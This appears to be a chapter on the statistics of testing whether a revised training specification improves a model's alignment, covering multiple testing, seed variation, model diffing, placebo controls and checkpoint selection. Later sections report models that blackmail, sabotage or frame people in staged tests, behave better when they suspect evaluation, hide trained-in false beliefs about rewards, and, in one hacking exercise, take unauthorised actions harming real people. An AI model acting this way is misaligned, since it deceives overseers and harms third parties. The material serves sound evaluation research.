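Both procedures reduce false alarms by making real differences harder to detect, so they are a poor choice for safety checks when missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose that in the illustrative table, the models trained on specification B help with harmful requests more often than those trained on A, with a p-value of 0.041. This difference is not significant under either procedure, so a developer who applied either one mechanically would drop the result.

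If $q$ is the probability that the harm is real, following it up is worthwhile when

$$q \times \text{cost of a missed harm} > (1-q) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If missing a real harm is 20 times as bad as investigating unnecessarily, the developer should investigate whenever the probability $q$ that the harm is real is above about 5%. Estimating $q$ requires judging how plausible the harm was before the test, because the p-value doesn't give this probability. A simple policy is to name the serious harms in advance, test each at an uncorrected level of 5% or even 10%, and treat any positive result as a reason to train and test more models.

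The developer can also reverse the burden of proof, as in an equivalence test, and clear specification B only if the data show that no harm has increased by more than a set margin. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because B has to pass every test. If B increases one harm by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, requiring B to pass every test reduces power. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a specification that changes nothing passes all ten only 11% of the time.

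### Training on 49 values and testing 66

Anthropic's constitution describes far more than ten behaviours. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 211 principles from the constitution and kept 66 values that a single reply can show. One of these, giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting, is close to the flattery example. They fine-tuned a separate model on each value and measured how far it followed the other values.

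They used four open base models and two training methods. One method trains the model to imitate example answers, and the other trains it on pairs of answers, one of which fits the value better. They found enough pairs for only 49 values, so each combination of base model and method gives a table of 49 trained values (rows) by 66 tested values (columns).

The test has 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, or about 340 scenarios for each value. A judge scores how well each reply follows the value. If the original model's average score is $a$ and the fine-tuned model's is $a'$, the entry in the table is

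$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

An entry of 0.5 means training closed half the gap to perfect adherence, and −1 means the trained model never follows the value.

One table has 3,234 cells. If training had no effect, testing every cell at the 5% level would produce about 162 false positives. Holm's correction would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.000015. Each row also comes from one trained model, so chance variation in that training run can affect all 66 cells in the row. A modest effect in a single cell is therefore weak evidence that training on one value changes another.

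Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether they could predict the pattern of the whole table before training. For each value, they compared the base model's internal activity during replies supporting the value with its activity during replies opposing it. They then measured how similar these differences were for each pair of values. The best predictions of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual results, compared with 0.05 for predictions from the values' written descriptions.

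That correlation can be sound even though many single cells aren't. If the errors in the cells are unrelated to the predictions, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{true}}$ and $V_{\text{error}}$ are the variances of the true effects and the errors. Errors of this kind weaken a correlation on average. If they made up half the variance, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.45. The predictions came from the base models, so accidents in the later training runs can't have influenced them.

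The table and the predictions could still match by chance, and the table's 3,234 cells are not independent observations, because cells in a row share a training run and cells in a column share the original model's score. But even if the table held only as much information as 49 independent observations, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.15, and the correlation of 0.45 would be about three standard errors from zero. A Mantel test accounts for this kind of dependence by shuffling the value labels, which moves whole rows and columns together. Liu and colleagues use this test to compare how two models represent 266 values.

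The results also partly replicate across the eight tables. The average correlation is about 0.91 between tables from the same training method and about 0.65 between tables from different methods. The 0.91 is partly due to shared data, because a peculiarity in the examples for one value would affect all four base models. The two methods used different data, so the 0.65 is better evidence about the values themselves, although every table is based on the same scenarios and judge.

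In another experiment, they trained one model on each of 64 specifications, each a random set of six values. Specifications whose values had more similar internal representations produced models that kept to them more reliably after the researchers inserted a contrary reply into the conversation (correlation 0.43, p = 0.0005). One run per specification is enough here because the claim is about a trend across 64 separately trained models. Random variation between training runs scatters the points around the trend, and the p-value accounts for that, but this variation would matter much more in a comparison of any two of the models.

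### Nine categories from one pair of models

In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the model trained on the public's constitution had a lower bias score than the standard model in all nine social categories. A sign test treats each category as a coin toss. If the constitutions made no difference, the chance that all nine would favour the same model is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = 0.004$$

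This result would pass Holm's first threshold in a list of ten tests, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The coin comparison assumes that the scores are independent, and all nine come from the same two models. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that is slightly more likely to reply that it can't tell will score lower on age, disability, religion and all the other categories. A new seed could produce that tendency without any change to the constitution. In the refusal study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, most of the difference between seeds was a general shift of this kind.

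We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose the two constitutions are equally good, and training moves the nine differences up or down by normally distributed amounts. The chance that all nine have the same sign depends on the correlation between them:

| Correlation between categories | Chance that all nine agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 63% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the apparent evidence. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for these models, because that would require several training runs for each constitution. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measured cognitive biases in models trained with three seeds, describes the effect of seeds on these biases as largely unexplored.

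Correcting the p-value for nine tests would not help, because no adjustment for multiple tests changes what the test measures. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which rest on one answer per question. The sign test can support the claim that these two models differ in bias. To support a claim about the constitutions, Huang and colleagues would have needed more models trained on each one. They could then have averaged the nine categories into one bias score per model, so that each training run counted as a single observation.

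Training the standard model again with a new seed would be a good start. If the two standard models also differed in the same direction in all nine categories, the original result would be much weaker evidence.

### Choices made after seeing the results

A developer can run many tests without noticing. Suppose the flattery result isn't significant, so the developer tries another judge, then a stricter definition, then a different temperature. Trying three wordings, two temperatures, two judges and two definitions makes 24 analyses. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 71%. The real chance is lower because the analyses share data, but it is still well above 5%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply, and that many have no principled default, so each one looks reasonable after the fact.

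Using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data can also raise the false-positive rate. If the developer checks for significance after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 questions and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%. The developer can keep that rate at 5% by planning the five checks in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each.

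Developers usually save several checkpoints during training and have to pick one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 training runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, about the size of the gap in the illustrative pair. But in 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 separate questions gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35).

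Much of the visible variation therefore could not help developers pick a better model. Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same questions inflates the result, which the researchers call same-item optimism. A developer who tests ten checkpoints of model B for flattery and reports the lowest rate, but uses the last checkpoint of model A, introduces this inflation into the comparison.

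Picking a seed has similar effects. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests methods in which a model trains on its own answers. In the first run of one method, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems it had previously got wrong and lost the ability to solve 11. It gained 19 and lost 29 in the second run, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third. A researcher who stopped after the first run, or reported only the best of the three, would have described a harmful or useless method as an improvement.

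*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect in conventional classifiers using AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised the score by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The seeds produced equally good classifiers and the best one scored highest only by luck, so the inflation practically disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 examples.

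Fine-tuned language models don't always behave like this, since different seeds can produce real differences in behaviour. With the illustrative run-to-run standard deviation of 2.1 points, the best of four models trained on specification B would flatter about 2.2 points less than their average. Testing on more questions would confirm this advantage. The developer could sensibly release that model, but its advantage over the average would come from its seed rather than the specification.

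Some developers have a program try many prompts or settings and keep the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to report the result without inflating it. They freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then randomly split questions that the search didn't use into two parts. They weight the candidates by their scores on one part and measure performance on the other. Averaging over many splits estimates how well the selection rule works on new questions. In their experiments, reporting the winner's own score instead could change whether tuning appeared worthwhile.

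### Searching for unexpected differences

Somebody has to think of a behaviour before any of these tests can check for it. Automated searches, often called model diffing, look for differences that nobody specified. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of search. Both start by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

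In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method runs the replies through a separate model and uses a small network called a sparse autoencoder to convert that model's internal activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The method then selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies, and a language model turns these into hypotheses.

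The researchers then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided whether one reply showed the behaviour more than the other and, if so, which one. Frequency is the share of prompts where the judge found a difference, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the hypothesis was right about which model showed the behaviour more. The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the simpler one described behaviour in more general terms.

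They found some real changes. Google's preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. For a small model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%), but it was right on all 17. If the models had not differed, the chance of 17 correct verdicts would have been about 1 in 131,000, small enough to remain significant after correcting for thousands of hypotheses. Only the simpler method detected that this model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

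Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its replies to these prompts. When a search finds no change in values, the prompts may have failed to reveal one.

*Diff Mining* avoids some of this dependence by looking at probabilities that never show up in a reply. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. With their recommended settings, the procedure is:

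1. Run the original and fine-tuned models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists and report the 100 most frequent.

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. The resulting tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The choice of text mattered here too. Multilingual text brought up colour words connected to a belief about Spanish answers. The method also found more relevant tokens than an earlier one based on internal activity, especially when the training data included unrelated text.

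The list needs careful reading, though. "Population" appeared at 7.7% of positions and matched a belief about quoting countries' populations, but "for" appeared just as often and matched none of the beliefs. The researchers knew the 52 beliefs when they looked for matches, whereas a developer comparing two specifications would have no such list to check against. The procedure also returns 100 tokens for any two models that differ at all, including two runs of the same recipe. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as an initial pass for finding leads to investigate.

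Earlier searches relied even more on inspection. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They kept features where the typical difference in probability exceeded a fixed threshold, then examined the results largely by hand. The threshold excludes small differences, but we can't use it to estimate how many large ones would appear by chance.

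### Tests for any difference at all

Some statistical tests check only whether two models' outputs differ in any way. They compare output distributions, meaning the probabilities of all the replies a model could give to a prompt. Researchers developed several of these tests to check whether a company selling access to a model has secretly substituted another one.

Model Equality Testing uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Given a function $k$ that scores how similar two replies are, its square is

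$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are replies from one model and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the other. If the models are the same, replies are as similar across models as within each, and the result is zero. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with 25 prompts, ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each from each model, and similarity measured character by character. The tester shuffles the model labels 100 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. With 100 shuffles it can't fall much below 0.01, so this version could never pass Holm's first threshold in a list of ten tests.

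Other tests use the models' probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) summarises a rank-based test that checks where one model's replies rank among about 100 replies from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token many times and compares the average log-probabilities that the two models give to each candidate token.

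A significant result from any of these tests may have nothing to do with values. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one large discrepancy to a provider that left out the space at the start of each reply. A non-significant result is weak evidence that two models behave the same, because a test can miss real differences. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power to detect compressed copies of smaller models, and its power was usually close to its 5% false-alarm rate.

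Two fine-tuned variants have different weights, so their output distributions almost certainly differ too, and as *AgentProv* (2026) explains, a test with a suitable similarity function will detect any difference given enough samples. It would also detect the difference between model A and a second model trained on specification A. To find out whether the specification matters, the developer could train several models on each specification and measure the discrepancy between every pair. If pairs from different specifications are clearly further apart than pairs from the same one, the specification has affected the models' behaviour. A permutation test that shuffles the specification labels among the runs can check this.

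### From a lead to a finding

Suppose a search for differences between models A and B produces 40 hypotheses. The search picked differences that stood out in one set of replies, so they look larger than they are, and some are flukes of the prompts. Testing all 40 hypotheses on new questions, with Benjamini and Hochberg's correction, removes most of the flukes and might leave 12.

Those 12 are probably real differences between model A and model B. Testing on new questions can't determine whether the specification caused them, because the search also finds differences that arose by chance in training, and those appear on new questions too.

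The developer therefore has to train new models on both specifications and test the 12 hypotheses on them. With six runs per specification, a permutation test can pass Holm's first threshold for 12 tests, 0.004. This test should exclude the original A and B. If they differed by 6 points through luck alone, including them as one of six pairs would add a full point to the average gap. The correction covers 12 tests instead of 40 because the new models were not used to choose the hypotheses.

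## When a real difference is an improvement in alignment

Suppose the developer trains many more models, and the average flattery rate settles at 20% for specification A and 17% for specification B. Chance no longer explains the gap. But more runs can't show that the new guidance on flattery caused it, or that models trained on B treat users better, because any systematic difference between the two recipes affects every run, whatever its seed.

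### Length, quantity and quality

A revision usually changes the training conversations as well as the guidance. If B's passage on flattery is twice as long as A's, a program that writes conversations from each part of the specification may produce twice as many from that passage. The conversations may also be better written, perhaps because a newer model wrote them. Either change could reduce flattery even if the new guidance added nothing.

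Developers need to know what caused an improvement if they are about to write the next revision, but not if they only want to release the better model. For example, "Explain why flattery is harmful" is bad advice for the next revision if the model improved because it was trained on more conversations about flattery.

The developer can rule out length as the explanation by expanding A's passage to the length of B's without adding B's ideas, much as Li and colleagues compared explained values with an equally long list of subrules. Training both models on the same number of tokens can rule out the quantity of training data, but the model with longer replies then sees fewer conversations. Kutasov and colleagues instead cut their datasets to exactly 8,000 conversations each, repeated some of their measurements and got similar results.

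Their first test of fictional stories has a weaker control. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on ordinary conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. The first model misbehaved less, but it had also trained on 14 million more tokens. Training the second model on the same amount of unrelated fiction would have tested whether the subject of the stories mattered. In a later set of stories, AI characters set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the researchers don't know whether those themes are needed or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would be enough.

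Quality is harder to separate from content, because the same step can change both. In the rewriting step that made a large difference in *Teaching Claude Why*, the model reads the relevant section of the constitution and then improves its draft. Leaving out that step removes both the constitution and the second draft. A better control would keep the second draft but have the model read an irrelevant text instead of the constitution.

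### Placebo specifications

A placebo specification extends this idea to the whole recipe by putting a document on an unrelated subject through the same procedure as the real one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a control that starts from a document about careful work instead of ethics. Its scenarios cover subjects such as cooking, astronomy and home repair, and exclude conflicts between people, which would have reintroduced ethical material. The researchers also removed stock phrases that a model could have learned to react to. A third of the system prompts in the constitutional data had opened with "Deployment context:", and 60% of some control texts had opened with "This assistant".

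The match was still imperfect because the researchers could list only 25 distinct principles of careful work, compared with 40 for the constitution. They made up some of the shortfall with more scenarios for each principle. *ATLAS* (2026) instead compares an informative constitution with a random one.

In the flattery example, the developer could keep specification A and add a passage about formatting tables that matches B's new guidance in length and number of training conversations. If models trained on this placebo flatter users 18% of the time, something other than the guidance caused 2 of the 3 points. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting the remaining 1-point difference would take about 70 runs per recipe even with unlimited questions, compared with eight for a 3-point difference.

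Controls can also change more than their designers intend. Han wanted to know whether short training answers made the Korean model more willing to answer questions it should have left open. One control cut the original long answers to the length of the short ones. This kept each answer's opening, which tends to commit to a view, but removed much of what followed, so the share of answers with a clarifying question dropped from 34% to 9% and the share with a hedge from 52% to 24%. The control's results fell between those of the short and long versions, which Han had decided in advance would leave the cause unresolved.

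### Fewer answers

A model can also flatter less by answering less. In this version of the illustrative pair, A gives an opinion every time and B sometimes declines:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
| Gives an opinion | 500 | 425 |
| Flatters the user | 100 | 85 |
| Flattering share of opinions | 20% | 20% |

Write $a$ for the share of questions on which a model gives an opinion and $f$ for the share of those opinions that flatter. The flattery rate is $af$, and the change from A to B splits exactly into two parts:

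$$a_B f_B - a_A f_A = f_A(a_B - a_A) + a_B(f_B - f_A)$$

The first part is $0.20 \times (-0.15)$, or −3 points, and the second is zero. The whole improvement comes from declining to answer.

Han applied this formula to stereotyped answers. In one model with additional safety training, answering less often lowered the rate by 9.6 points, while the formula's second part raised it by 0.4. Across 17 comparisons between trained models and the original, the second part never reached half a point. Han warns against treating the second part as a measure of the model's underlying prejudice, because the two models answer different questions. If B mostly declines when it would otherwise have flattered, the opinions it still gives will look franker even if it is just as inclined to flatter.

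Whether declining is an improvement depends on the question. A model should decline to guess which of two strangers committed a theft if it doesn't have enough information to tell, but a user who asks about a business plan wants an opinion, so B's 75 refusals replace one fault with another. Harshness can also look like an improvement. A model that condemned every plan would score a perfect 0% on a test made up of weak plans, so the test needs some strong plans too, with a separate count of how often each variant disparages them.

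### Training on cases like the test

Even a change caused by the content of the training data may not extend beyond the test. Kutasov and colleagues investigated this with Claude Sonnet 4 in three staged scenarios where a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

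The first dataset had about 10,000 scenarios of a similar structure, with only the answers in which the assistant behaved well. For the second, answers were generated with an extra instruction to think about ethics, which was removed before training. The third had none of these scenarios and instead showed the assistant advising a user who faces a dilemma.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
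|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look the same on this test. The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. They report that training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures like this one, whereas the advice model had the best overall score of the models they compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like cases.

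A developer who trained B on conversations about weak business plans could be misled in the same way. The remedy is to measure flattery on topics the training data didn't cover, perhaps poems, medical theories or plans to leave a job.

The advice result also has another possible explanation. The advice answers went through the rewriting step, but Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the test-like answers. Without rewriting, the advice data gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, much worse than the 3% from test-like cases with ethical reasoning. The success therefore depended on the quality of the answers as well as the kind of scenario. A fairer comparison of the two kinds of scenario would use rewritten answers for both.

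### An ablation "within error bars"

The researchers ran an ablation, leaving out the step that improves the wording of the users' questions to see what it contributed. The misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference they call "within error bars". They don't define the error bars or mention training any version with a second seed.

If the bars cover only variation in testing, the phrase means that the test didn't detect a difference between these two models. That would be unsurprising, since a difference between 1% and 2% isn't significant with fewer than about 1,100 independent answers per model. Such bars would leave out run-to-run variation, so they couldn't show how much the step contributes to the recipe. The step may still have halved the misbehaviour rate, so the result doesn't show that it is useless. When the full recipe already scores 1% on a test, there is little room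 for the test to show a benefit. On the log-odds scale, the change from 2% to 1% is larger than the change from 22% to 15%.

The other ablation doesn't depend on how the error bars were calculated. With one run on each side, the 18-point gap between 1% and 19% would be significant unless runs varied by more than 6.5 points, and the refusal and Greek studies found variation of 2.1 and 4.4 points. The drop from 22% to 15% is less certain. Only one side varies, because the original model is a fixed starting point, so the drop would be significant if runs varied by less than about 3.6 points. The 19-fold reduction reported for the rewriting step is fragile because its denominator is only 1%. If the true rate were 2%, the reduction would be about tenfold.

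### When one variant suspects a test

Current models can usually tell a test from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested when nobody has asked. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of trials in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

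This can create a difference between variants that disappears in ordinary use. If a model suspects a test on a share $s$ of the questions, its measured rate is

$$s\,r_{\text{suspects}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{does not}}$$

Suppose both illustrative models flatter users on 12% of questions when they suspect a test and on 22% when they don't. Model A suspects a test on 20% of the questions and model B on 50%, so their measured rates are 20% and 17%. Users who don't arouse suspicion still get flattery 22% of the time from either model. If documents about honesty tests in B's training data cause the extra suspicion, every model trained on specification B will have it, and replications will show the same false improvement.

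Variants can also differ in how they react to being told they are being tested. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable took a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between the versions grew from 23 percentage points to 46. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, though it may have suspected a test anyway. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

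Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models succeeded less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured did. Its success rose when the description was right and fell when it was wrong. A variant could therefore score worse because it misunderstands the purpose of the test more often.

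Counting how often each variant mentions a test is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models act on it. An investigator model with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this does not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

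An evaluator can test whether suspicion affects the gap between variants A and B by running both with and without a cue that the question is a test, and reporting how much the gap changes. Comparing only replies that show no suspicion would be flawed because suspicion is itself a result of training, so the remaining questions would differ between A and B. Han identified the same flaw in comparing only answered questions. Han controlled for length in a similar way. A model trained to write briefly gave required investment warnings about 22 points less often than the original. When Han told both to write to the same length, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and couldn't be distinguished from zero at 200 or fewer. Han could not confirm afterwards which model had served some of these replies.

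Developers can also intervene inside the model. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes how Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less suspicion that it was being tested and misbehaved more. This is a reason to distrust good scores from a model that voices such suspicion, though suppressing the features may also affect behaviour in other ways.

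### Realistic scenarios and real conversations

More realistic tests reduce a model's suspicion only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the test environment, such as an implausible file system, from suspicion caused by the task. Engineers can fix the environment, but a model asked to do something nobody would currently entrust to an AI still has good reason to suspect a test. Flattery is easier to test realistically, because people ask for opinions on business plans every day.

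For ordinary behaviours like this, the developer can test a model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, about the same share as for transcripts of real use. Across 60 forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

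Small changes were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat a guess of no change in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed by less, it did so in only 3 of 9. A fall from 20% to 17%, a factor of 1.18, would be one of these smaller changes. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. A comparison of two variants should be less affected by such mismatches, since both reply to the same conversations in the same environment.

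Comparing A's misbehaviour rate among users last month with B's this month would be unreliable, because rates within a single release often varied more from week to week than they changed between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Assigning users to A or B at random over the same weeks would avoid the problem, but would expose people to an untested model.

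Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found them useful for ordinary chat. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and involve little tool use.

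Real conversations also contain few opportunities for rare acts. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs 3 times in 100,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### How small a difference can matter

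A p-value doesn't measure how much a difference matters. With 100 runs per specification and enough questions, the developer could detect a difference in flattery of about 0.8 percentage points. Whether eight fewer flattering replies per thousand matter depends on how many people ask, what the flattery does to them and how much the revision worsens other behaviour. The rate also weights all flattery equally, whether it is praise for a bad poem or for a plan to spend someone's savings.

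Flattery is a common, mild fault. Suppose that specification B also doubles the frequency of a severe act, such as leaking a user's private data, from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. If every conversation were a request for an opinion, B would produce 3,000 fewer flattering replies per 100,000 and one more leak. Many people would think that a bad exchange, but the tests would show only the benefit. Two fixed models with flattery rates of 20% and 17% can be told apart with about 2,600 answers each, even without pairing. Detecting the difference in leak rates would take about 2.4 million conversations per model. The 500-question test would have a 1% chance of containing a leak by model B.

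Testers therefore stage situations in which severe acts are more likely. If situation $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of real use and the model misbehaves in it at a rate $r_j$, the overall rate is

$$\sum_j w_j r_j$$

A staged test estimates $r_j$, the rate of bad behaviour in one situation, but not how often that situation arises in real use. *Teaching Claude Why* reports a drop from 22% to 1% in such a test, but nobody knows how often a real assistant will be able to blackmail an engineer. Staged tests can still rank two variants. If B does better in every severe situation, it is safer whatever the weights are, but if it does better in some and worse in others, the ranking depends on the weights.

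A severe act can also matter without any comparison of rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with internet access that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. In 9 of 43 runs (95% interval 11% to 35%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. If a successor took no such actions in 43 runs, the difference would be highly significant, but the successor's true rate could still be as high as 7%. A 7% rate would be a real improvement, but it would still be unacceptable for a model with the same access.

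Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found its justifications for this belief invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked targets even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under that belief is weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

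## What a report of an alignment improvement should contain

People outside a company can rarely retrain its models and often can't see its test questions, so they have to judge a claimed improvement from what the company publishes. The details can matter a lot. In research on mathematical reasoning, several published gains disappeared when other researchers repeated the tests.

### Gains that vanished on retesting

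Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested released models whose makers had reported better mathematical reasoning after extra training. The original papers had used different software, different temperatures, and from 1 to 64 answers per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model with the same software and type of processor, using the best settings for each model. They ran each of three small problem sets ten times and each of three larger sets three times.

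The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The next table gives the average and standard deviation of scores over ten runs. The last four models started from the first.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
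| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement in any of the three versions. FastCuRL's gain was smaller on the newer competition, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. Of the models trained from this starting point, they consider only DeepScaleR's improvement robust. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for its own starting model.

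The retest may underrate some models. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement, and that recent gains on AIME 2024 fall within the spread of the starting model's runs. That spread is the right comparison for a single run, but the standard error of a ten-run average is only about a third as large. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, while its lead on AIME 2025 is less than one. The ± shows the spread, so a reader who mistook it for a margin of error would overlook the strength of the AIME 2024 result.

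None of the models were retrained, so the paper's seeds control only how a finished model samples its answers. DeepScaleR's gain is therefore well supported for the released model, but a second training run with the same recipe might do worse.

Many papers don't give readers enough information to notice such problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate, because reviewers who classified the same papers agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also found that alignment tests often measure something with a disputed definition, such as harmlessness. A report on flattery therefore needs to define it, ideally with examples of replies that do and don't count.

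### What existing guidance covers

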